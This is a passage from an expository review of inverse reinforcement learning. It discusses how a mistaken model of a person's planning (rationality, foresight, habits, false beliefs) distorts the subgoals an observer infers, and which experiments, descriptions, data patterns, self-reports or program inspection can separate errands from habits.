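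Jacob and colleagues simulated five agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in a maze with five exits of unknown value. Their model predicted 44 per cent of the agents' moves, compared with 20 per cent for a softmax model. It recovered the search depths almost perfectly, and they think the remaining errors came from the inferred values of the exits. However, they had given the model the agents' exact search procedure, including the formula the agents used to judge squares at the edge of the search, so it had to infer only the depth and the exit values.

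The gain was much smaller with real people. In chess, the model predicted 44.2 per cent of moves, compared with 43.8 per cent for the best alternative. The inferred search budgets rose with the players' ratings and available thinking time, so they probably reflect something real. But Jacob and colleagues knew that the chess players wanted to win, and they learned the values of positions from about 6 million moves before fitting the search budgets.

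Recent work has let foresight vary from moment to moment. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Their method learns one reward function and several policies, each of which adds up the reward over a different number of steps. It then learns how much weight to give each policy in each situation. It predicted 65 per cent of actions correctly in the crossing task and 72 per cent in the overtaking task, compared with 55 and 63 per cent for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight.

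These gains on human data are substantial, but they are better evidence about the planner than about the goals. The inferred reward was consistent with the one the standard method found, and nobody knows the participants' true rewards. Kim and colleagues also predicted actions better when they learned the reward first and the weights afterwards than when they learned both together. In the corridor, the added flexibility could let an observer explain away a real errand by deciding that the person is short-sighted only on the square where they turned off.

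### Which wrong planners are harmless?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors about the planner an observer can afford. They suppose that the observer knows the person's whole policy and finds a reward function that would produce it under the assumed planner. The result is good enough, by their weaker standard, if it has the same best policies as the true reward. For an observer who assumes the softmax rule, this is guaranteed exactly when the person's real planner satisfies the following condition in every state:

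argmaxₐ π(a|s) = argmaxₐ Q(s,a)

The action the person takes most often has to be the best one, and the proof also requires every action to have a nonzero probability. Otherwise, the person's mistakes can follow any pattern. For example, the person may slip into one alcove on 40 per cent of passes and into another on 1 per cent.

A strong habit breaks this condition. If someone wants only to leave but turns in at the fourth alcove on most walks, their most frequent action there is not the best one. The observer infers a reward under which turning in is the best choice, and so infers a false subgoal.

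A weaker habit meets the condition but can mislead an observer who is looking for subgoals. Suppose the person turns in on three walks out of ten, and observers assume β = 1 and the usual step costs. An observer who fits a flat reward function concludes that a visit is worth about 3 to the person, which is less than its cost of 4, so walking on is still best. Another observer has to decide on each walk whether the alcove was a subgoal, and starts from odds of 1 to 20. When the person turns in, the odds rise to 2.7 to 1 in favour, so this observer infers an errand on each of those three walks.

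Skalse and Abate's stricter standard requires the inferred reward to rank all policies correctly, not only the best ones. An observer who assumes the softmax rule can still meet this standard if the only error is a wrong β. If the observer assumes perfect planning, any error in that assumption means the inferred reward fails even the weaker standard.

A wrong β is harmless here, even though it decided so many cases in the corridor. As Villin and colleagues point out, a wrong β amounts to a wrong scale for the rewards, and a flat reward function can be rescaled to correct for it. Subgoal methods usually fix the size of the rewards, so they can't make this correction.

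A person with β = 0.5 who wants only to leave makes about 1.2 needless visits per walk. An observer who assumes β = 2 and fits a flat reward infers a step penalty of 0.5 instead of 2, which does no harm. But if the observer fixes the step penalty at 2 and looks for subgoals, they will mistake every visit for one, at odds of about 150 to 1. An observer who assumes too low a β misses real subgoals.

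Errors in the discount factor γ are worse for flat rewards. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the two functions rank all policies identically. They prove that any error in γ or about where actions lead, however small, can produce a distance of about 0.5, which they consider very large.

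Suppose, for example, that a reward function gives someone a reward of M for entering an alcove and a penalty of M/γ for stepping out. For a person with discount factor γ, the two cancel exactly, so an observer who assumes γ can't distinguish this reward function from one without them. But if the person's real discount factor is 1 per cent lower, the later penalty weighs 1 per cent less, and each visit is worth M/100 to them. M can be as large as we like, so even this small error in the discount factor can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong.

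Subgoal methods have some protection against this error, because a structure that attaches one positive reward to each subgoal can't contain a large reward followed by a matching penalty. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards may remove their negative results. For example, if only one transition carries a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best. The restriction helps only if the person's wants have that form.

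### How large are the errors in practice?

These theorems are about the worst case. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove another worst-case result in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, then argue that it is unlikely to matter much. When actions are continuous, such as how far to turn a wheel, a model of the person can be almost exactly right and the squared distance between the inferred reward and the true one can still be more than half the largest possible. But this requires the person's behaviour to depart from the model at exactly the actions in the record.

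Under milder conditions, they prove that the expected error has a limit:

E[(θ̂ − θ)²] ≤ (2/c) · D

θ is the number that describes the true reward and θ̂ is the observer's estimate. D measures how far the assumed action probabilities are from the real ones in the states the person visits. The constant c is larger when behaviour responds to the reward in a way that narrows θ down sharply. The main condition is roughly that an action that loses favour as θ rises never regains it. Hong and colleagues give a simple exception, a grid of nine squares where going up is best for low and high values of θ but not for those in between.

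Under the formula, a better model of the person lowers the limit on the error, but it doesn't guarantee that the error is small. If the observer's discount factor is 0.98, the person's is 0.97, there are five actions, and rewards are at most 3, then D can be as high as 500 under Hong and colleagues' formula for short-sighted people. In their grid experiments the squared error could never exceed 9, so the limit would rule out no possible error unless c were above about 110.

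The experiments are more reassuring than the formula. In one set, simulated agents crossed an 8-by-4 grid in which 30 per cent of moves went astray. They could try for a distant goal worth 3 or settle at a nearer waypoint worth 1. Some agents underestimated the risk of going astray, and others cared too little about the future. The observer inferred the value of the goal while assuming that the agents had neither bias. Its errors were small when D was small and grew less than proportionally as D rose.

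Hong and colleagues also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They trained a network to imitate the players and had an observer infer the pad's position. The error in the inferred position fell as they moved the observer's model of the player from a near-perfect pilot towards the imitation network.

In both experiments the observer had only one number to infer. One experiment fixed the waypoint's value in advance, so the observer couldn't have inferred an extra waypoint, and Lunar Lander fixed the number of pads at one. The results therefore apply to inferring the value or position of a known goal, not the number of goals.

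Skalse and Abate object to Hong and colleagues' use of the numerical distance between the inferred and true rewards to measure error. If every reward is tiny, a reward function and its exact opposite are numerically close, although they rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate also object to the assumption that one reward function fits the data best, since usually many do. These are fair criticisms of the theorem, but they don't invalidate the experiments, in which the inferred number had a plain meaning. Numerical distance has a further drawback for subgoals. If a visit must be worth more than 4 to the person to justify the trip, inferring 4.1 when the true value is 3.9 adds a stop, and the reverse error removes one.

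If an observer models someone's irrationality correctly, that irrationality can even make it easier to infer what they want. In an example from *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), a rational agent keeps away from a hole whatever the rewards nearby are, so its route doesn't show which reward is larger. An over-optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger one. An observer who knows about the optimism can learn what this agent wants from its mistake.

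### Errors that add, remove or move a subgoal

None of these studies measured how errors about the planner affect the subgoals an observer infers, so we can only extrapolate from their results. Recent work has identified several more ways an observer can be wrong about a planner, and most of them seem likely to make the observer infer subgoals that don't exist.

One mistake is to overestimate what a person notices. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated drivers on a road with traffic cones, parked cars and patches of ice. A driver who took everything into account steered around both patches. One with a moderate tendency to overlook ice drove over the first patch, and one with a strong tendency drove over both. An observer who assumes that drivers notice everything might conclude that the last two wanted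 to drive over the ice.

Banerjee and colleagues could estimate such tendencies from behaviour when the observer knew the rewards. They simulated 1,000 drivers and recorded 125 trips by each. The estimates were more accurate for a tendency to overlook cones (10 points lost for hitting one) than for a tendency to overlook parked cars (100 points lost). When overlooking an object risked a large penalty, the simulated drivers usually attended to it despite their bias, so the bias had little effect on their driving. The biases with the most serious consequences may therefore be the hardest to detect.

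The record may also lack something the person saw. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that in fields such as healthcare, sensible decisions can look poor because the data omit information the decision-maker had. They look for the smallest changes to the recorded observations that would make the person's actions optimal. In the corridor, someone may have stepped into the fourth alcove to let a trolley pass. If the record shows only the person's position, the observer will wrongly infer either a slip or an errand.

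People also change as they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for handling people's errors assume a fixed policy, and it studies agents that are still learning. A newcomer looking for the way out might try several alcoves in their first week and none afterwards. An observer who assumes one fixed policy for both periods would wrongly expect more visits to the alcoves.

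An observer who attributes too much of the behaviour to the planner misses real subgoals. This can happen by assuming a low β or a short search. Assuming a short search can make a real errand in the side passage look like a planning error.

A person's false belief can instead lead an observer to infer a goal in the wrong place. The Lunar Lander players didn't allow properly for gravity and often crashed before they had travelled far enough sideways. An observer who assumed they were skilled pilots would tend to infer that the landing pad was closer to the crash site than it really was. An observer would likewise misplace the subgoal of the person who miscounts the alcoves.

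### Why subgoals are more exposed than final goals

An observer usually infers a final goal from the whole path, but may infer a subgoal from a single turn. Suppose the person could have turned back towards the entrance on any of the nine squares but kept going. At β = 1, each step forward favours the exit over the entrance as the final goal by a factor of 55. At β = 0.1, where choices are almost random, all nine steps together still favour the exit by a factor of about 37. A single visit to the fourth alcove favours a subgoal by a factor of 55 at β = 1, but only 1.5 at β = 0.1. An observer who is badly wrong about β can therefore still be right about the exit, but the same error would reverse their conclusion about the alcove.

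A flexible subgoal structure can also hide errors in the planner. Suppose someone enters the fourth alcove out of habit once on each of ten walks. An observer who allows for only one goal has to treat the visits as slips, but the chance that ten slips would all fall on the same one of nine alcoves is about 1 in 390 million. This observer can tell that something is wrong with the model, but not what. An observer who allows for subgoals adds one in the fourth alcove, fits every walk almost perfectly, and has no reason to consider habit.

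A penalty on extra subgoals helps against isolated slips but not against a habit, because the penalty stays the same while the evidence for the false subgoal grows with every repetition. Checking predictions on more walks along the same corridor doesn't help with habits either.

Final goals lose much of their advantage when people fail to reach them. A walk that ends at the exit is strong evidence that the person wanted to leave, whatever the observer assumes about their planning. But when a player's spacecraft crashes halfway to its landing pad, the observer's guess about where it was going depends on how good a pilot they think the player is.

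## What evidence beyond the demonstrations can narrow the choice?

A person might walk down a corridor on an errand or out of habit. Both explanations predict the same walk, so observing more walks along the same corridor can't separate them. To separate them, an observer can change the corridor, get a description of the task, look for structure across many demonstrations, or ask the person. If the agent is a machine, the observer can also read its program. Each kind of evidence rules out some explanations but requires its own assumption.

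### Changing the corridor

Suppose someone turns in at the fourth alcove on nearly every walk, which already makes a random slip very unlikely. The observer could empty the alcove and say so, tell the person that it isn't a shortcut to the exit, or lock the front of it and leave open a longer way in from behind. The remaining explanations predict different responses:

| Explanation | The alcove is empty | It is no shortcut | Only the longer way in is open |
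|---|---|---|---|
| Errand (wants the contents) | Stops going in | Keeps going in | Takes the longer way if the contents are worth it |
| Habit | Keeps going in | Keeps going in | Walks on |
| False belief (thinks it is a shortcut) | Keeps going in | Stops going in | Takes the longer way if it still looks quicker |

None of these changes alone separates all three explanations, but the first two together do. The third shows roughly how much the errand is worth to the person. If each step carries a penalty of 2 and the person walks five extra steps to get in, the contents must be worth at least 14 to them, 10 for the extra steps plus 4 for the ordinary visit.

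A single walk after such a change can be better evidence than any number of identical walks before it. In the earlier calculation, a habit was twice as probable as an errand, however long the observer watched. Suppose the observer now empties the alcove. At β = 1, someone who only wanted the contents has a 98 per cent chance of walking past it. If someone with a habit would walk past only 5 per cent of the time, one such walk changes the odds from 2 to 1 for the habit to about 10 to 1 for the errand.

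The result depends on that 5 per cent, which is an assumption about planning. If the announcement breaks the habit half the time, the same walk leaves the odds about even. Further walks then add little, because someone who has dropped a habit probably won't resume it.

If the person keeps going in, the observer has ruled out the coat as the reason, but not other errands. The person may go there for a moment's quiet, which the observer can't remove. The test also assumes that the person hears the announcement, believes it and otherwise wants what they wanted before. But a locked door may make them curious, and an announcement about the alcove tells them that somebody has been watching.

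*Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026) gives a general account of when an experiment is necessary. It studies environments whose behaviour depends on past events. In its example, a freight planner avoids a route for one period after each late delivery on it, believing that delays persist. The company's records include the route and the late deliveries, but no shipment sent along the route just after a delay, so they can't show whether the planner is right. A single shipment sent just after a delay would test the belief.

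Murjani and Patel prove that if two models give the same probability to every history the current way of acting can produce, the odds between them stay at the prior odds for any amount of data, even if the data cover every state in the models. They checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics. They also give an algorithm that runs two models side by side and searches for a situation both can reach in which some action would produce different results. If it finds one, taking that action there is an experiment that can separate the models. In three of their four test environments, the existing way of collecting data could not separate the models, but in each case the algorithm found an experiment that did.

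The same mathematics applies to a person if the observer's "actions" are changes to the corridor and the "results" are what the person does next. An observer who only watches is then in the freight planner's position. However, the algorithm compares two models that are already written down. Murjani and Patel leave open the harder problem of a large class of models that nobody has listed, which is the problem that arises with an unrestricted planner.

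Such a planner can match any result with a habit, such as "turn in at the fourth alcove unless somebody has said it is empty". Simplicity counts to some extent against such habits. Ten yes-or-no experiments have 1,024 possible patterns of results. The errand explanation predicts one pattern from a single fact about what the person wants, while a habit made up to fit the results takes about one extra bit per experiment to describe. But describing a planner that always acts like someone who wants the coat takes only a few extra bits in total, however many experiments there are. Experiments can therefore refute a habit the observer specified beforehand, but not every planner that someone might describe later.

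### Descriptions of the task

A description of a demonstration can supply some of the information missing from the movements. *Learning Rational Subgoals from Demonstrations and Instructions* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2023) pairs each demonstration with a short description, such as "collect wood, then craft boat". The system isn't given definitions of the terms, and the demonstrations aren't marked to show where each step ends. For each term, the system must learn a classifier that estimates whether the subgoal has been achieved in a given state of the world.

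The method works as follows:

1. Turn the description into a diagram of stages, one for each subgoal, with arrows for the permitted orders. Descriptions can use "then", "and" and "or".
2. Using the current classifiers, search for the cheapest way to complete the rest of the task from the states in the demonstration.
3. Score each recorded action by how rational it was, given those costs.
4. Find the division of the demonstration into stages that gives the highest total score.
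5. Adjust the classifiers to raise that score, and to make each demonstration fit its own description better than other descriptions.

The score in the third step is the softmax rule again:

Rat(s,v,a) = exp(−αJ(s,v,a)) / Σₓ exp(−αJ(s,v,x))

Here v is the current stage, J is the lowest cost of finishing the task after taking action a in state s, and the sum runs over every available action x. The number α plays the same role as β, and the researchers set it in advance.

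Because J covers the whole task and not only the current stage, actions that prepare for a later stage are not wrongly counted as mistakes. For example, someone whose task is "mine gold, then craft boat" may sensibly pick up wood on the way to the mine. A planner that considered one subgoal at a time would treat this as a detour.

Luo and colleagues tested the system in Crafting World, a grid where an agent gathers materials and makes things from them. It completed 99.6 per cent of tasks whose descriptions it had seen in training and 97.8 per cent of tasks that combined familiar subgoals in new ways. The best alternative, a form of inverse reinforcement learning, completed 36.5 and 1.8 per cent. In Playroom, where a robot moves continuously around a room with obstacles, the system completed 82.0 and 78.2 per cent, compared with 38.2 and 31.5 per cent for the best alternative.

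Those are large gains, and the results on new combinations suggest that the system learned subgoals it could reuse. But the scores only measure whether it completed tasks. Part of its advantage over the imitation methods came from planning with a known model of the environment, which those methods didn't do. The researchers also defined the tasks, so every description listed the right subgoals in a permissible order.

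If a description is that reliable, it makes it much easier to tell an errand from a slip or a habit. "Fetch coat, then leave" means there was one errand, and "leave" means there was none. Outside an experiment, the person writing the description may omit a step that seems too obvious to mention, or include one that they always take but don't need.

The assumed planner can still matter even when the description is accurate. Suppose the description is "fetch coat, then leave", and the person steps into the fourth alcove for the coat and then into the fifth out of habit. An observer who doesn't yet know what "fetch coat" means can link it to either alcove and treat the visit to the other as a slip. With the usual step costs, the softmax rule makes the walk equally probable in both cases, at any value of β. The observer knows there was one errand, but to find out where it was, they would need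 demonstrations in which the coat hangs somewhere else.

Luo and colleagues also count how often one subgoal comes before another in the demonstrations, and use the counts to suggest steps towards new goals. On tasks with four or five subgoals, their search considered 4,311 situations to reach a 70 per cent success rate, compared with 19,220 for a search without subgoals. The counts are therefore useful for planning, but they are weaker evidence about the demonstrators, because an order that people keep out of habit produces the same counts as one that the task requires.

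### Patterns across many demonstrations

Descriptions take effort to collect, so several researchers have looked for conditions under which demonstrations alone reveal the structure of a task. In *Identifying Selections for Unsupervised Subtask Discovery*, Qiu, Zheng and Zhang (2024) start from the idea that a subgoal works like a filter. If thousands of people wander the corridor at random, where they stand has no effect on which way they step. But among the walks that reach the coat, people outside the fourth alcove turn in unusually often, so keeping only those walks creates a link between place and action. Statisticians call a variable that filters data this way a selection variable.

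Qiu and colleagues want to distinguish a selection variable from two other kinds of hidden variable. A confounder influences both the state and the action, as the weather might. An intermediate variable passes an influence along, so that the state affects it and it affects the action. If the hidden variable is either of these, then state and action become independent once we know its value. If it is a selection variable, they remain dependent. This difference leads to three tests:

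- The state and the action are still dependent once we know the hidden variable.
- The hidden variable still carries information about the next action once we know the next hidden variable.
- The next state doesn't depend on the hidden variable once we know the current state and action.

Qiu and colleagues prove that the first condition is enough to identify a selection variable, that the first and second together are necessary and sufficient, and that the third is necessary. The first result assumes that every independence in the data follows from the causal diagram, rather than from influences that happen to cancel out. It also assumes that the hidden variable plays only one of the three roles, the same one at every step. When they later relax the one-role assumption, meeting the first condition shows only that there is a selection somewhere among the hidden variables.

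The assumption that matters most for habits is that none of the diagrams has an arrow leading directly from the state to the action. Qiu and colleagues defend this by arguing that a policy describes an inference from states to actions, not a cause. But in a habit the state causes the action about as directly as it could, since arriving at the fourth alcove sets off the turn. If an observer labels each step of a habitual visitor's walk "before the visit" or "after the visit", the labels pass all three tests, although the visitor wants nothing in the alcove.

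One of the researchers' own data sets consists of sequences of colours, and they calculated each action as the difference between the current state and the subgoal. The state therefore influenced the action directly, but the tests still indicated a selection variable. The tests seem to detect that something organises the behaviour into stages, which could be an intention or a routine.

Qiu and colleagues find the stages with an algorithm that searches for a small set of patterns, each several steps long, whose repetitions add up to the recorded data. The algorithm penalises patterns that overlap or are too short. In their experiments, they also gave the algorithm the number of subtasks, though they expect an upper limit to be enough.

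They applied the algorithm to 100 simulated drives along two routes that cross twice, and it divided every drive into three parts at the crossings. This follows from their definition of a subtask, which requires separate subtasks wherever different drives call for different actions in the same place. But the only task in each drive was to follow one route to the far end. A driver who didn't know about the other route would have no reason to think of the crossings as places to reach. The boundaries come from having both routes in one data set, and would presumably disappear if the observer analysed either route alone.

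For reusing skills, it may not matter whether an inferred step was a real subgoal or just a habit that every demonstrator shared, because both would be equally reusable. In a simulated kitchen, an agent learned from demonstrations of two tasks, each with four steps such as moving a kettle and opening a cabinet. It then had to carry out new combinations of those steps. Qiu and colleagues' method earned more reward than three other hierarchical imitation methods, including on a task with five steps.

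Shehab and colleagues proved a more exact guarantee for reward machines, the diagrams of task stages, but it requires the agent to plan by a known rule. If the agent behaves differently in the same place after two different histories, those histories must have led to different stages. Their algorithm collects all such pairs of histories and finds the smallest machine that puts the two histories in each pair in different stages.

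How much an observer has to see depends partly on the building. When the researchers put a hallway between the rooms in the patrol example, they used histories of nine events instead of six, because the agent needed more events to reach the later stages. Machines that nobody can tell apart in one building might lead to different behaviour in another, which is another reason to change the environment.

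The observer must also know in advance which events can move the agent to a new stage. If the record includes only "entrance" and "exit", no machine can represent a person who turns into the alcove the first time they pass it but walks past it the second time. The observer could tell from the poor fit that an event was missing, but not whether that event was collecting a coat or completing a routine.

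Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, also infer reward machines from expert behaviour. They search for the machine with the highest posterior probability, and an agent that optimised the inferred reward performed well. But a method that returns only the most probable machine doesn't show whether others fit equally well, as many did in one of Shehab and colleagues' block-stacking examples.

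Details of movement can also be evidence of stages. *Behavioral evidence for the hierarchical execution of sequential movements* compares two models of people making a series of reaching movements. Both models use optimal control theory and differ only in whether the plan has a hierarchy, so the comparison is well controlled. Many of the recorded movements fitted the hierarchical model but not the flat one. The comparison still assumes that people control their arms roughly as the theory describes, and a flat planner of some other kind might produce the same movements. A hierarchy in the movements also does not show that the person wants anything at the intermediate points.

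### Asking people for their plans

Researchers can ask people to write down a plan instead of inferring how they organise it. In *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation*, Correa, Sanborn and colleagues (2025) used a game called Lightbot, in which a robot has to switch on all the lights on a grid. Participants wrote a program for the robot from five basic actions, such as "walk" and "turn left", and could define up to four subroutines, which are named sequences that the program can use repeatedly.

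The analysis covered 171 people, none of whom had taken more than three programming courses. Each received ten tasks and earned a larger bonus for shorter programs. In one task, many people wrote a subroutine for "walk, walk, walk, switch on the light" and used it three times. This shortened the program from 18 instructions to 13.

The programs contain information that the robot's movements don't. For another task, the researchers show three programs that make the robot take the same steps but group them differently. Someone who watched only the robot couldn't tell which program a participant had written.

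People preferred programs that reused a subroutine often, even when another program was equally short or shorter. Correa and colleagues modelled this preference with the restaurant rule, under which each use of a subroutine makes further uses more likely. They compared models using a score that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. Their model, combined with a preference for fewer steps, scored 25,680, while a model that combined the same preference with one for short programs scored 30,549. This result is more convincing because the bonus rewarded short programs, which should have helped the second model.

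These findings are about how people group the steps of their plans into subroutines. A subroutine, like an option, need not be something the person wants. A written plan that includes "step into the fourth alcove" shows that the visit was not an accident, but the person could equally have had an errand there, a habit of going there or a mistaken idea of the way out.

The researchers also discarded some of the most relevant evidence. Before fitting the models, they standardised the programs, which changed 52 per cent of them. They removed at least one single-use subroutine from 28 per cent of the programs and put its instructions back into the main sequence. This is reasonable for a study of reuse, and the model comparison was similar without the standardisation. But a single-use subroutine can't be there to save space, so the person may have named those steps because they thought of them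 as a separate aim.

Correa and colleagues say they can't be sure how the programs their participants wrote relate to the plans people use when they act. The participants solved each task once, never performed the actions themselves, and used an interface that encouraged them to plan in subroutines. An earlier experiment by Correa, Ho and colleagues gives a further reason for caution, because the subgoals people named were only slightly more likely than chance to lie on the paths they actually took.

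The observer can also ask the person in the corridor, "Why did you go in there?" The answer should help most when the cause was a false belief, because someone who thinks the alcove is the way out will say so and has no reason to hide it. The answer is less reliable for habits, because a person who hasn't noticed the habit may come up with a plausible errand. Answering is also an action, so the observer must assume something about how people choose what to say. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers a policy for speaking as well as one for walking. Still, a planner that produced both the walks and the answers would have to fit much more behaviour, and many simple habits that explain the walks would not explain the answers.

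### Reading the program

When the agent is a machine, the observer may be able to look at the process that produces the behaviour. Suppose a robot has to put block A into storage, but block B is in the way. The robot's main program calls a smaller program to grip B. The smaller program first turns on a radio, which plays the same role here as the fourth alcove. It then grips B, and the robot finishes the task.

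Two programs could produce this behaviour. The first has one goal, holding block B, and lists turning on the radio and closing the gripper as ways to achieve it. It turns on the radio, detects that it still isn't holding B, and closes the gripper. Listing the radio is a mistake, perhaps left over from an occasion when the vibrations shook a block loose. The second program has two goals, holding B and enjoying music, and lists turning on the radio as the way to achieve the second, which makes it a subgoal in this program.

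On an ordinary run, both programs produce the same movements, but their code is obviously different. An experiment could also tell them apart. If someone places block B in the gripper beforehand, the first program has nothing left to do, while the second still turns on the radio. An observer who reads the code can predict this result, and those of many other experiments, without running any of them.

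The observer still has to interpret the code. Naming a variable "enjoyment" doesn't mean the robot enjoys anything, and a programmer could swap the names without changing what the robot does. Something counts as a goal because of its role in the program, for example if the program keeps acting until that condition holds. That role is easy to see in a six-line program, but a trained neural network may have no part that corresponds neatly to a goal. For people and animals, the evidence is even more indirect, as with the dopamine recordings that Ke and colleagues compared with the rewards they had inferred.

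Even a complete understanding of the code may not settle what the robot as a whole wants. Suppose the robot is running the second program, so the part that grips B wants music and the rest of the robot only wants A in storage. One could say that the robot wants both, or that it wants A in storage and has a part with a different goal. If the part were an employee carrying out a manager's instructions, most people would say that the employee likes music and the company wants the block moved. They might call it a lapse if the part were an impulse that the rest of someone's brain disowned.

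The robot's preferences about its own preferences could help to decide. The robot might have another part that reviews its programs and recommends changes. If this part keeps recommending deleting the music goal, we have good reason to regard the music as an intrusion. If it examines the music goal and leaves it in place, much as a company might accept the cost of decent working conditions, the music looks more like something the whole robot wants. If the robot has no such part, both descriptions may be equally good.

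People often have preferences about their own behaviour, like the smoker who wishes to quit. The person who turns in at the fourth alcove every day might say, when this is pointed out, that they would rather stop, or that they have come to enjoy it. Either answer would be useful to a helper deciding whether to lock the alcove. But an observer who lets the answer decide what the person really wants is assuming that people's considered views about their behaviour should count for more than the behaviour itself, which is also a normative assumption.
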